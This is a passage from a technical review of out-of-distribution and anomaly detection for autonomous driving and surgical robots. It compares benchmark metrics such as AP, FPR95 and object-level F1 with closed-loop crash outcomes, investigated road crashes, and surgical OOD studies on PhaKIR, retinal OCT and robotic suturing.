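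Chan and colleagues made SegmentMeIfYouCan to provide more varied real images. At least three people reviewed the labels of each image, and the team keeps the labels private, so developers must submit their predictions to a server. In the anomaly track, an unknown object such as an animal or a horse-drawn carriage can appear anywhere in the image. The obstacle track scores predictions only on the road surface, and its official task is to find anything that blocks the road, whether or not the network was trained to recognize it.

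The obstacle track covers only part of that task, because the team chose objects that also count as unknown, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. It therefore doesn't test whether a system notices a familiar object in the wrong place, such as a stationary lorry, which matters for the crashes described below.

### High pixel scores and missed objects

Scores on these sets have risen steeply. The table compares the best results from the 2021 tests by Chan and colleagues with the best from a comparison in *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026), a paper that introduces a new road-anomaly detector. Average precision (AP) is close to AUPR. FPR95 measures false alarms because anomalies are the positive class. All figures are percentages, and the best AP and best FPR95 may come from different detectors.

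| Test set | AP, 2021 | AP, 2026 | FPR95, 2021 | FPR95, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 64.9 | 93.6 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 85.5 | 96.6 | 15.0 | 2.0 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

Mu and colleagues report an AP of 98.0% on Fishyscapes Static, the set with pasted objects. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) claims a further improvement on the obstacle track. By these measures, the older road benchmarks leave little room for higher scores.

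A developer can't assume that a detector with a high score on one set will also score high on a closely related one. RoadAnomaly21 extends an earlier set, RoadAnomaly, which supplied about a third of its images. In the comparison by Mu and colleagues, PixOOD has the highest AP of any detector on the earlier set, 96.4%, but on RoadAnomaly21 its AP is only 68.9% and its FPR95 is 54.3%. The results on the two sets may come from different versions of the detector.

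Pixel scores also hide missed objects. If a set of pictures contains one sofa of 10,000 pixels and five bricks of 100 pixels each, a detector that marks the whole sofa and none of the bricks catches 95.2% of the anomalous pixels. It meets the 95% requirement in FPR95 but misses five of the six objects.

Chan and colleagues therefore score connected regions as well. A labelled object counts as found if its overlap with the flagged region, divided by the combined area of the two, exceeds a threshold. The formula leaves out flagged pixels that correctly cover a neighbouring object, so a detector isn't penalised for merging two obstacles into one. A flagged region counts as a false alarm if too little of it lies on a real object. They combine both kinds of error into an F1 score and average it over overlap thresholds from 25% to 75%.

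An engineer can't infer the number of missed obstacles from a detector's pixel scores. The best detector in the original tests, which learned from example anomalies to be uncertain about unknown objects, had strong pixel scores on the obstacle track, with an AP of 85.1% and an FPR95 of 0.8%. But its F1 score was 54.2%. At the 50% overlap threshold, it missed 177 of the 388 obstacles and flagged 158 regions that weren't obstacles. At 25% overlap, it still missed 136. These counts are compatible with the low FPR95 because they use the pixel threshold with the best F1 score, whereas FPR95 uses a much more sensitive one. A partial outline might also be enough for a planner, since a few flagged pixels could be reason to brake.

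A detector based on feature density missed 145 obstacles at 25% overlap, only nine more than the detector that missed the fewest. But it also produced 10,972 false regions over 327 images, so many that a vehicle reacting to all of them would hardly move.

### Newer benchmarks

Recent datasets include weather, depth and time, which older ones mostly lack. *Spotting the Unexpected* (STU, 2025) uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and records the scene as points. *ReinSeg* (2026) evaluates a detector on 1,960 STU scans with 193.9 million points. Of these, 87,499 belong to anomalies, an average of about 45 per scan of nearly 99,000 points. Because the benchmark pools all points, one long recording can dominate the result, so *ReinSeg* also computes average precision separately for each of the 19 sequences.

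STU covers only clear daytime weather. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) has 52 scenes and 12,661 frames, recorded with six cameras and a LiDAR in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. The team placed ladders, shopping carts and boxes on or beside the road as unknown objects, and came across others during normal driving.

Yan and colleagues define an anomaly partly by where it is. An object outside the 19 known classes counts if it lies on or right next to a surface where vehicles drive or park. The scoring ignores a bench on the far side of the pavement, for example. This brings the labels closer to what a driver needs to know. They also score known and unknown objects together, with a threshold fixed on validation data, so a detector that flags too much scores lower for the cars and pedestrians it mislabels. Their tests show large gaps between how well models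 label known objects, rank anomalies and do both at once.

The weather coverage is more limited than it first appears. Clear scenes make up 47% of the test frames with unknown objects but contain 77% of the anomalous points, and snow accounts for 8% of the points, all from two sequences. If a benchmark pools the points, as STU does, a detector could fail in snow with little effect on its overall score.

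Other successors measure success differently. OoDIS adds labels for individual objects to the SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes images, and PANIC tests whether a system can group unknown objects into new categories. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025) introduced ISSU, which has separate tests on still images and on sequences. The SOS and WOS datasets test whether a system can track an unknown object through a video.

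Which method looks best can depend on which part of the image is scored. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) presents a detector that first finds the road and then looks for objects on it. On the obstacle images, its object-level F1 score was 43.2%, against 9.4% for the strongest alternative tested. The detector did poorly on RoadAnomaly, where anomalies also appear on pavements, in vegetation and in the sky. The obstacle result is more relevant to a vehicle's immediate safety, although an animal beside the road may move onto it within seconds.

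Mu and colleagues point to a gap in nearly all these sets. Detectors learn to respond to unfamiliar textures, so they may ignore a traffic cone or a rubbish bin in the driving lane because such things are common at the roadside. The team cut background objects out of Cityscapes images and moved them onto the road, creating over 6,000 training images with familiar textures in the wrong place. Their detector did very well on RoadAnomaly21 but reached an AP of only 77.8% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, 16 points behind PixOOD. They attribute the lower score to the detector's reliance on scene layout, which helps less with very small, isolated obstacles.

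Some benchmarks now test rare driving events instead of rare objects. Fail2Drive runs a driving model in simulated base scenarios and in altered versions of them, including one where a vehicle blocks the road completely. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports that SimLingo, an existing driving model, often kept its speed and hit the blocking vehicle, while a model trained on the moments before its own mistakes slowed and stopped. Over all the altered scenarios, the model trained this way had a success rate about 11 percentage points higher than SimLingo's. The obstacle was an ordinary vehicle, so an OOD detector would not be expected to flag it.

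### Do ImageNet rankings carry over to roads?

The evidence is indirect because nobody seems to have compared how the same detectors rank on ImageNet-scale sets and on road scenes. However, three older detectors appear in both the ViM tests on ImageNet-O and the road tests by Chan and colleagues. The table gives their AUROC on ImageNet-O and their AUPR on the road sets, in per cent, so the columns can be compared only by the order of the detectors.

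| Detector | ImageNet-O | Cleaned Lost and Found | RoadObstacle21 | RoadAnomaly21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.1 | 30.1 | 15.7 | 28.0 |
| ODIN | 63.0 | 51.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.4 | 55.0 | 20.9 | 20.0 |

The detectors rank in the same order on Lost and Found as on ImageNet-O. On RoadObstacle21, Mahalanobis and ODIN score almost the same, and on RoadAnomaly21 Mahalanobis comes last. Chan and colleagues explain that detectors built on the statistics of Cityscapes do worse when new images differ from it in general appearance. Lost and Found was filmed in the same way as Cityscapes, but the photographs in RoadAnomaly21 come from all over the world. Mahalanobis seems to lose its advantage when images have covariate shift as well as a new object.

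Three detectors are too few to establish a correlation, and the networks also differ. Detectors designed for whole images did poorly on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, which is a more robust finding. MSP had an object-level F1 score of 5.9% on anomalies and 6.9% on obstacles, and neither ODIN nor Mahalanobis scored above 10.0%.

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts road datasets into those with new objects, those with changed conditions and those with both. This could let a developer see whether a detector that does well on foreign streets is responding to new objects or only to the unfamiliar streets.

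### From recorded images to driving

A stronger test would put the detector in a vehicle and measure how the vehicle behaves. Most research on the link between benchmark results and vehicle behavior concerns driving models, not anomaly detectors. It compares offline results, measured on fixed recordings, with online results, measured while the model drives.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) describes two models that predicted a human driver's steering about equally well. One completed most of its simulated trips, and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The second model made a few short mistakes in bends that were not apparent from its average error. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) also concluded that offline testing is inadequate for finding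 safety violations.

The relationship doesn't seem to have improved with newer models. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) found an even weaker correlation in simulation than earlier studies had reported. They raised the correlation by more than 13% with a metric based on the model's uncertainty about what it has learned. This modestly supports the idea behind OOD detection, since such uncertainty should be highest on unfamiliar inputs. However, they used the metric to predict a model's overall driving performance, not to trigger a reaction.

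*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) used a vehicle-in-the-loop test, which includes a real vehicle in the test circuit, rather than pure simulation. It altered the sensor data in many ways and ranked the alterations by how much harm they did. For the camera model, none of the five alterations that caused the largest offline errors were among the five that caused the most failures while driving. In another comparison, between an offline loss measure and the failure rate, two of the five matched. These alterations are covariate shifts, so the result applies most directly to robustness tests, but it also counts against any argument that assumes the worst offline cases are the worst on the road.

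Offline metrics sometimes measure parts of a plan that the vehicle never uses. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared two versions of a driving model called ReCogDrive. On recorded scenes, the version trained further in closed loop planned a collision-free path 53.4% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the version trained further on recordings. A possible reason is that the simulator executes only the first point of each planned path before the model plans again. Closed-loop training improves that point, while the offline metric covers the whole path.

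### Monitors that can brake

The closest existing study tests monitors of collision risk. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) attached monitors to UniAD, a network that turns camera images into a planned path. They ran 20 dangerous scenarios 50 times each in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates realistic camera images as the vehicle moves. When a monitor first raised an alarm, the vehicle began braking to a standstill.

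They compared three monitors. A rule-based monitor checks whether the planned path comes too close to the predicted path of any road user UniAD has detected. RiskMonitor-T is a small network that estimates the risk from UniAD's internal features. RiskMonitor-G uses both those features and the predicted paths. AUROC in the table measures how well a monitor separates plans that lead to a collision from plans that don't. The other columns show the percentage of runs that ended in a collision in each scenario.

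| Monitor | AUROC | All | Stationary object | Frontal | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 63.9 | 36.6 | 85.2 | 70.0 |
| Rule-based check | 79.8 | 33.3 | 1.4 | 81.6 | 16.8 |
| RiskMonitor-T | 77.6 | 26.5 | 6.0 | 43.6 | 30.0 |
| RiskMonitor-G | 87.2 | 23.7 | 0.6 | 55.6 | 14.8 |

All three monitors prevented many collisions, so an alarm can help even when the vehicle's reaction is crude. But a higher AUROC didn't reliably mean fewer collisions. The rule-based check had a slightly higher AUROC than RiskMonitor-T, yet the vehicle crashed more often when using the rule. That AUROC gap is well within the margin of error, though, since the scenarios draw on only 14 recorded scenes. In frontal scenarios, where another vehicle approaches quickly, RiskMonitor-T prevented more collisions than RiskMonitor-G, although its AUROC was almost ten points lower. Timing is a likely explanation for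 these mismatches, because an alarm that comes too late to brake can still count as correct in an AUROC.

The study also tested a general measure of uncertainty. It ran UniAD's planning stage several times with parts of the network randomly switched off and measured how much the planned end points varied. This variation predicted collisions no better than chance, with an AUROC of 50.4%. The method is related to OOD detection, though it isn't an OOD detector in the usual sense, and the result suggests that a system's uncertainty about its plan can be unrelated to how dangerous the plan is.

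Every scenario in NeuroNCAP is dangerous, so the benchmark doesn't penalize needless braking. To estimate how often the monitors would raise false alarms, Xiong and colleagues used nuScenes, a collection of ordinary recorded driving, and counted alarms as events instead of scoring single images. They compared the monitors on four planning networks and looked for periods in which the planned path came within a metre of another road user. With one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G caught between 34% and 54% of these periods, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%. Xiong and colleagues say this doesn't establish that the monitor is ready for use.

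In the nuScenes data, the planner had not detected the object in 10.6% to 20.7% of planned collisions. In the rest, it had detected the object but still planned a path too close to it. Even a perfect anomaly detector would therefore not have helped with most of these failures, although the recordings show ordinary city traffic and may understate the role of unknown objects.

A weakness of closed-loop tests is that collisions are rare unless the scenarios are built to cause them. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested five ways of running an object detector on 155 simulated routes with three traffic patterns each, 465 runs in all. Braking could not have prevented most of the collisions. Each method had between two and eight preventable ones, too few to rank the methods, and the paper describes the experiment as a test of braking behaviour, not of driving safety.

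Detection delay gets little attention in the road benchmarks, and the usual pixel metrics don't measure it. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, includes it. Each action such an agent takes changes what it observes next. In tests with a simulated lunar lander, several detectors easily recognised corrupted observations, but delayed observations and changes in how the lander responded to its controls remained hard to detect. Each reading looked normal, and only the relation between action and result was wrong. A single-image benchmark cannot contain such a fault. A lunar lander has a much simpler task than a vehicle, and whether detectors for vehicles would show the same pattern is untested.

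### What failed in investigated cases

Official accounts of failures on the road rarely describe the situation that the benchmarks represent, in which a vehicle meets a kind of object its network has never learned. In the best-documented failure, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk.

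The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her variously as a vehicle, "other" and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would move into the vehicle's path. When it detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. The Board gave the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety procedures.

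A person with a bicycle combines two known classes, here in an unusual place. An anomaly detector might have flagged her, but the label "other" already indicated some uncertainty. That information was available for several seconds, and the prediction and braking software didn't use it well.

The robotaxi company Waymo has recalled its software over similar problems. It issued a recall in February 2024 after two of its vehicles in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes, and Waymo said its software had mispredicted the pickup's movement because of this orientation. Waymo issued another recall in December 2025 because its vehicles could drive past stopped school buses. Both cases involved familiar objects, but the first was a fault in prediction and the second was a fault in how the vehicle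 responded to a traffic rule.

These cases are not a representative sample. Investigators look at serious or repeated failures by companies with large programmes, and nobody files a report when a vehicle stops safely for a fallen ladder. But the cases show that a system can fail badly with objects that ImageNet-O, OpenImage-O and most road benchmarks would count as in-distribution. The moved traffic cones of Mu and colleagues and the blocked road in Fail2Drive resemble what happened in Phoenix more closely than any collection of unknown objects does.

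### The case for a separate layer, and the case against

Researchers who build anomaly detectors argue that a vehicle needs one regardless of what the benchmarks measure. In *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022) say that networks trained on a fixed list of classes will inevitably meet objects outside it, and call these objects extremely safety-critical. Delić and colleagues explain that a segmentation network has to give every pixel a known label, so it may label a fallen crate as road, and the planner then treats that patch as clear. An anomaly score can prompt the planner to steer around the patch or start a fallback.

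*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that a vehicle has to detect when it leaves its operational design domain, because engineers demonstrate that it is safe only within that defined set of conditions. A detector therefore has to recognize unusual weather and unusual interactions between road users, as well as unknown objects.

Researchers who favour system-level testing reply that a component's score is a poor guide to how the whole vehicle behaves. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) likens tests on fixed datasets to unit tests in ordinary software and calls them "ineffective in production" for vehicles controlled by neural networks. The paper's reason is that nobody can trace how a small prediction error will grow or fade as the vehicle drives. *EvoEye* (2026) accordingly defines a runtime monitor by its output, a collision risk between 0 and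 1, and the definition does not mention whether the input is novel.

The evidence on prediction favours this second group. Offline scores for driving models predict crashes poorly, and ranking risk monitors by AUROC didn't reliably show which ones prevented more collisions. Anomaly scores are a step further from the vehicle's manoeuvres, so there is no reason to expect them to do better. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment".

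System-level testing still doesn't make the detector unnecessary. *EvoEye* acknowledges that a monitor trained on a fixed set of drives may be unreliable in situations those drives rarely contained, which is itself an OOD problem. Simulated drives contain only the objects and events that someone thought to include. They are also expensive and slow, as *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) found across more than 90 papers on system-level testing. A road-anomaly benchmark can cheaply rule out a detector that misses half the obstacles on an open road, but a pass should not be taken as evidence of how the vehicle will behave.

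Researchers could settle the question by taking ten anomaly detectors with known benchmark scores, setting each to the same rate of false alarms on ordinary drives, and connecting them in turn to the same planner and braking rule. The scenarios would include unknown objects, familiar objects in the wrong place and empty roads. Researchers would then compare collisions, needless stops and the distance at the first alarm to see whether the benchmark had ranked the detectors correctly. Xiong and colleagues have already built most of this setup for risk monitors, with 20 scenarios and one planner.

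## Do benchmark results carry over to surgical robots?

Detector rankings on ImageNet don't carry over to surgical images. In a 2025 benchmark that allows a direct comparison, the detectors that lead on ImageNet are among the worst at flagging unfamiliar surgical scenes. There is less evidence about the robots themselves. Two studies connect detection to a robot's task, but in neither did an alarm stop a robot.

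### What surgical robots do on their own

Automated vehicles already steer themselves, but *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes robot-assisted minimally invasive surgery as fully manual, with a trained surgeon directing every movement of the instruments.

Research systems do more, but mostly small, frequent tasks such as grasping a needle, suturing, cutting and tying knots. On a common five-level scale of surgical autonomy, most research falls between level 1, where the robot assists the surgeon, and level 3, where it carries out a task by itself under the surgeon's supervision. Many earlier suturing systems needed modified needles or special tools, which are hard to bring into an operating room because hospitals can use only approved equipment.

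The harm a perception error can do depends on how much control the software has. If it only labels organs on a screen, a wrong label may mislead the surgeon but doesn't move anything. If a robot relies on a distance estimate to approach the retina, an error of a fraction of a millimetre could drive a needle into it. If a learned policy moves the needle directly, only the surgeon and any limits built into the controller can prevent a wrong movement.

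### Three medical benchmarks

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, extended the OpenOOD code to medical images. They assembled three benchmarks from 14 datasets and ran 24 post-hoc detectors on each:

- MIDOG uses microscope images of tumour tissue. The classifier separates dividing cells from lookalikes and from other tissue.
- PhaKIR uses video of gallbladder removals. The classifier names the surgical instrument in view.
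- OASIS-3 uses brain scans. The classifier separates people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition.

Each benchmark includes shifted-ID, near-OOD and far-OOD images. The near-OOD group includes some images of known classes that differ so much from the training data that the classifier probably can't be trusted on them. For example, the OASIS-3 classifier was trained on MRI scans, so CT scans of people from the same study count as near-OOD.

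A detector scores higher on the three benchmarks if it flags shifted images of known classes, but on the full-spectrum test in OpenOOD v1.5 it scores higher if it accepts them. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that medical training data are often too scarce for a model to generalise well, so detecting the shift may be more useful.

### Gallbladder surgery as a test set

The full PhaKIR dataset has eight videos from three hospitals, with labels for 19 kinds of instrument. Gutbrod and colleagues used only the six videos from one hospital, to avoid differences between hospitals. They kept six instrument classes with enough images and added a seventh class, "No-Instrument". This left 2,769 smoke-free frames with an instrument and 1,891 without. A ResNet-18 trained on four of the operations reached an F1 score of 80% on a fifth.

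The table shows the AUROC (%) of three detectors. MDSEns is a version of the Mahalanobis score that combines distances from several layers of the network instead of using only the last one.

| Group | Images | MSP | ViM | MDSEns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted ID | medium smoke, instrument still clear | 23.8 | 63.6 | 45.7 |
| Shifted ID | heavy smoke, instrument no longer clear | 40.3 | 81.1 | 84.4 |
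| Near-OOD | gallbladder removals with other instruments (Cholec80) | 61.7 | 68.4 | 96.7 |
| Near-OOD | bowel surgery with other rigid instruments (EndoSeg15) | 54.2 | 83.3 | 94.8 |
| Near-OOD | robotic instruments in pig kidney surgery (EndoSeg18) | 34.6 | 91.7 | 99.9 |
| Far-OOD | polyps inside the bowel (Kvasir-SEG) | 28.5 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Far-OOD | eye surgery through a microscope (CATARACTS) | 36.6 | 60.6 | 97.0 |

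MSP does worse than chance on five of the seven sets. On EndoSeg18, the classifier often mistook the robotic instruments for a "Grasper", with an average confidence of 94%, compared with 79% when it gave that label to ID frames.

Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke often drifts through parts of the picture without an instrument, which the classifier largely ignores. That would explain a score near 50% on medium smoke, but not one of 24%. The low scores probably also reflect which operations the test frames came from. The smoky frames come from five operations, four of which also supplied the training images, while all the clear frames come from an operation not used in training. A smoky picture of a patient in the training data may well score as more normal than a clear picture of a new patient.

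The low MSP score on Kvasir-SEG partly reflects correct answers. The classifier confidently labelled many of the polyp images "No-Instrument", and that label is correct for 990 of the 1,000 images in the collection, much as "scuba diver" was correct for the Aqualung photographs. A surgical system should still notice that its camera is inside the wrong organ.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. In these results, FPR95 measures false alarms, as in the road-scene benchmarks. The paper's text describes the reverse, but the published PhaKIR percentages correspond to whole numbers of the 427 normal test frames. On Cholec80, FPR95 was 15% for MDSEns and 85% for ViM. If software checked one frame per second, MDSEns would raise about nine false alarms a minute and ViM about 51.

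### The leaders on ImageNet come last

Gutbrod and colleagues also ran the 24 detectors on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test, which includes OpenImage-O but not ImageNet-O. The table gives AUROC in per cent for seven of the detectors. SCALE and NNGuide, like ASH, adjust the energy score using the network's features.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K near | PhaKIR near | PhaKIR far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
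| SCALE | 94.0 | 81.4 | 39.0 | 46.8 |
| ASH | 93.8 | 79.6 | 40.2 | 65.1 |
| NNGuide | 92.4 | 77.7 | 38.0 | 40.9 |
| MSP | 84.9 | 76.0 | 50.2 | 32.5 |
| ViM | 90.5 | 72.1 | 81.1 | 55.3 |
| MDSEns | 73.8 | 54.5 | 97.1 | 98.5 |
| Residual | 61.0 | 48.4 | 77.0 | 57.3 |

SCALE, ASH and NNGuide are the top three detectors on near-OOD ImageNet images, but all three are in the bottom four on PhaKIR. The best four on PhaKIR rank 19th or lower on ImageNet. Across all 24 detectors, the rank correlation between the two sets of near-OOD results is about −0.64. This is weaker evidence than 24 independent methods would give, because several of the detectors are close variants of one another. Still, a developer who chose a detector by its ImageNet rank would have done worse on PhaKIR than one who chose at random.

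The reversal applies to convolutional networks. The ImageNet scores appear to come from the usual ResNet-50. With large transformers such as EVA02-L, a Mahalanobis score already performs best on ImageNet. Nobody seems to have repeated the surgical comparison with a large transformer.

The reversal may occur because medical images vary less. The average spread of pixel brightness was 0.149 for the PhaKIR training domain and 0.226 for ImageNet-1K. This lower variation and the small number of classes may make the features of normal images cluster more tightly, so that distance from the cluster becomes informative. Gutbrod and colleagues offer this explanation as a starting point for research rather than a finding. Krumpl and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the reversal on ICONIC-444.

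MDSEns may do well because it detects new cameras more than new instruments. It uses early layers, which respond to colours, edges and simple shapes. On MIDOG, it scored at least 98.9% on the near-OOD tumour images made with different equipment or staining, but only 71.5% and 73.8% on the two sets made in the same institute with the same equipment and stain. Its ImageNet results show the same pattern, with 93.3% on Textures but 48.3% on SSB-hard, where the classes are new and the style is familiar. Gutbrod and colleagues mark its results as potentially misleading for this reason.

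Every near-OOD set in PhaKIR comes from a different video collection from the ID frames, so a detector can score well by recognising the collection. A fairer test would use unknown instruments filmed by the same camera as the ID frames. Gutbrod and colleagues could have used the instruments in the six videos that had fewer than 80 training images, but they discarded them.

MDSEns also had an advantage because it combines its layers with a rule fitted to both ID and OOD examples, and the benchmark's OOD validation images come from the same collections as the near-OOD test images. Lee and Kang showed how much such tuning can inflate a score. But it can't fully explain MDSEns's results, because MDSEns also did well on the two far-OOD collections, which the tuning left out.

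### Screening a distance signal in eye surgery

*Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery* (Jungo, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2023) studied a robot that holds an injection needle with a built-in optical probe. The probe uses optical coherence tomography, which measures depth from reflected light. It records a one-dimensional signal about 700 times a second, and each signal reaches 2.49 mm ahead of the needle. A neural network finds the surface of the retina in each signal to determine how far away it is.

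The researchers wanted to reject bad signals before they reached that network. They grouped ten consecutive signals into a small image, covering about 14 milliseconds, and passed it through an image network pretrained on ImageNet. For each of the network's nine blocks, they had computed the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features over 334 normal images. The detector, called MahaAD, adds up the distances from those means:

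$$s(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{9} \sqrt{(f_k(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(f_k(x)-\mu_k)}$$

The system rejects all ten signals if s(x) exceeds a threshold. Unlike the Mahalanobis score used for ImageNet, this score does not need classes because there is only one kind of normal signal. It also uses early layers, as MDSEns does.

The data came from four eyes of dead pigs, with about 900,000 signals from each. Jungo and colleagues used three eyes for training and validation and the fourth for testing. In the first experiment, they corrupted between 0% and 90% of 2,000 test images with noise, blur, stripes, shifts and four other alterations. The largest shift, 100 pixels, moves parts of the signal by 0.37 mm. They then measured the average distance error on the images that each detector let through.

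With MahaAD, the error stayed almost constant however many images were corrupted. Four other methods did worse than no screening because they rejected many good images and passed corrupted ones. One of these, which used the distance network's own uncertainty, a measure closely related to MSP, was already unsuitable when a fifth of the images were corrupted.

A classifier trained to recognise four of the eight corruptions matched MahaAD in this test but did worse on the four it hadn't seen. In a second experiment, on 258 naturally corrupted images and 258 normal ones, MahaAD again came first and the classifier did clearly worse. MahaAD's mistakes were mostly on borderline images, such as corrupted ones with a structure that resembled a retina.

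The first experiment set each detector's threshold using the share of images that were corrupted. If 40% were corrupted, each detector rejected the 40% it scored as most unusual. In an operation, a system has to fix its threshold without knowing how many bad signals will arrive. The second experiment couldn't measure distance errors, because nobody could mark the retina in the corrupted images. Both experiments used recordings, so neither tested how the robot would control the needle after a signal was rejected and it had no distance estimate.

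### Returning a needle to the surgeon

Empleo and colleagues trained several copies of a diffusion policy, a network that controls the robot's movement directly. It starts from a random movement and refines it in steps into a useful one. Each copy uses the camera image and the robot's position to predict the next eight movements, and the robot carries out four of them before the copies predict again. The training data were about 100 needle insertions in a simulator. A program with access to the exact positions of the needle and the entry point generated them, without demonstrations from surgeons.

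The alarm depends on how much the copies' predictions differ. The variance is 0.005 if four copies place the needle tip at 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0 mm, but 4.5 if they place it at 10, 13, 7 and 10 mm. A statistical test compares the largest variance with variances from normal runs, and the system is meant to hand control back to the surgeon if the difference is significant at the 5% level.

The copies can disagree even when the situation is familiar. If there are two good ways around an obstacle, two copies may go left and two right, and the variance will be high even though each plan is sound. Empleo and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the alarm. It could also affect the movement, because the robot follows the average of the predictions, which here would lead straight into the obstacle.

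They tested four disturbances:

| Disturbance | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| needle dropped | 12 | dropped at step 8, flagged at step 30 |
| camera moved to a poor angle | 8 | flagged throughout |
| practice tissue moved during the approach | 9 | not always flagged |
| practice tissue moved after insertion | 27 | flagged around step 70, after the move |

The delay after the dropped needle probably arose because the tissue or the robot's arm mostly hid the needle from the camera. The missing alarms during the approach are less worrying because the training runs had included many tissue positions, so the policy could adjust to the new one.

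These results don't give a detection rate. For each disturbance, Empleo and colleagues took the highest uncertainty across all runs at each step and applied the test to those values. An alarm therefore shows that at least one run was uncertain enough, but a surgeon would be supervising a single run. They also let the policy continue after each alarm to watch what it did, and it often tried to correct itself and complete the insertion. The experiment therefore didn't show whether a surgeon could take over in time, or how many handovers would have been unnecessary.

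They added a second safeguard that doesn't depend on recognising anything as unfamiliar. Once the needle is in the tissue, the controller keeps its tip inside an ellipsoid around the wound:

$$h = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{3} \left(\frac{d_i}{r_i}\right)^2 \ge 0$$

Here $d_i$ is the tip's distance from the centre along axis i, and $r_i$ is the ellipsoid's half-length along that axis. If the half-length is 10 mm, a tip 6 mm from the centre along that axis gives h = 0.64 (safe), and a tip 12 mm away gives h = −0.44 (unsafe). As h approaches zero, the controller removes the part of the movement that would cross the boundary. This could stop the robot from tearing the wound even if the OOD alarm failed. Empleo and colleagues could apply the method only to a recorded movement, because the simulator couldn't run the control loop faster than once a second. The research version of the da Vinci surgical robot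 accepts at least 100 commands a second.

### Which surgical changes are new classes?

Most changes between operations are in how known things look. Whether a change counts as a new class also depends on what the model has to classify.

| Change | New class? | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| smoke | no | PhaKIR, shifted ID |
| blood or reflections | no, unless they hide the object | none separately |
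| another hospital's camera | no | RobustSurg |
| unusual anatomy | no for an oddly shaped liver, yes for a structure with no label | brain scans with lesions in OASIS-3 |
| new instrument | yes, unless the model labels every tool simply as "instrument" | PhaKIR, near-OOD |

Unusual anatomy may be the most important gap in the evidence, since the brain scans are only a rough substitute for it. MSP had an AUROC of 63% on scans with stroke damage and 49% on scans with large tumours, while ViM reached 98% and 97%. Those scans came from other collections, so ViM may again have responded partly to how the images were made.

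Instead of raising an alarm when the appearance of images changes, developers can make the model robust to the change. *RobustSurg* (Ali, Richards and colleagues, 2025) tries this with a network that labels every pixel of a surgical scene. The method first standardises the features of each image, which removes much of its colour and contrast. This also removes useful information, so a second step estimates which lost features matter for the task and restores them. A final step suppresses correlations between features if those correlations change when the image's colours are altered.

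They trained on gallbladder operations recorded in Strasbourg and tested on 150 frames from each of two German hospitals. The table shows mean intersection over union as a percentage. This is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, and averaged over the classes.

| Network | Strasbourg | German hospital 1 | German hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
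| DeepLabv3+ (baseline) | 87.7 | 44.5 | 41.0 |
| RobustSurg | 89.3 | 48.6 | 50.4 |

The gain of nearly 23% that Ali and colleagues report at the second hospital is relative. RobustSurg recovered about 9 of the 47 points that the baseline lost there, and 4 of the 43 it lost at the first hospital. The true drop in performance from changing hospitals may be smaller than these losses suggest, because the researchers split the Strasbourg frames at random. Nearly identical frames from one video could therefore end up in both the training and test data and raise the Strasbourg score.

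Results this poor would justify a warning about another hospital's images, which supports the decision by Gutbrod and colleagues to reward such warnings. If a later model stayed accurate on those images, the same warnings would be false alarms. The smoke test in PhaKIR couldn't reveal such a change, because it scores only whether a detector notices the smoke.

### One operation, one pig eye and a simulator

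These studies cover few patients, despite their many frames. All 427 normal test frames in PhaKIR come from one operation. The retinal detector's test signals come from one pig's eye, RobustSurg's German frames come from two operations, and the suturing study used no tissue. Frames from one operation have the same anatomy, lighting and surgeon, so adding more of them does little to show whether the results would hold for another patient.

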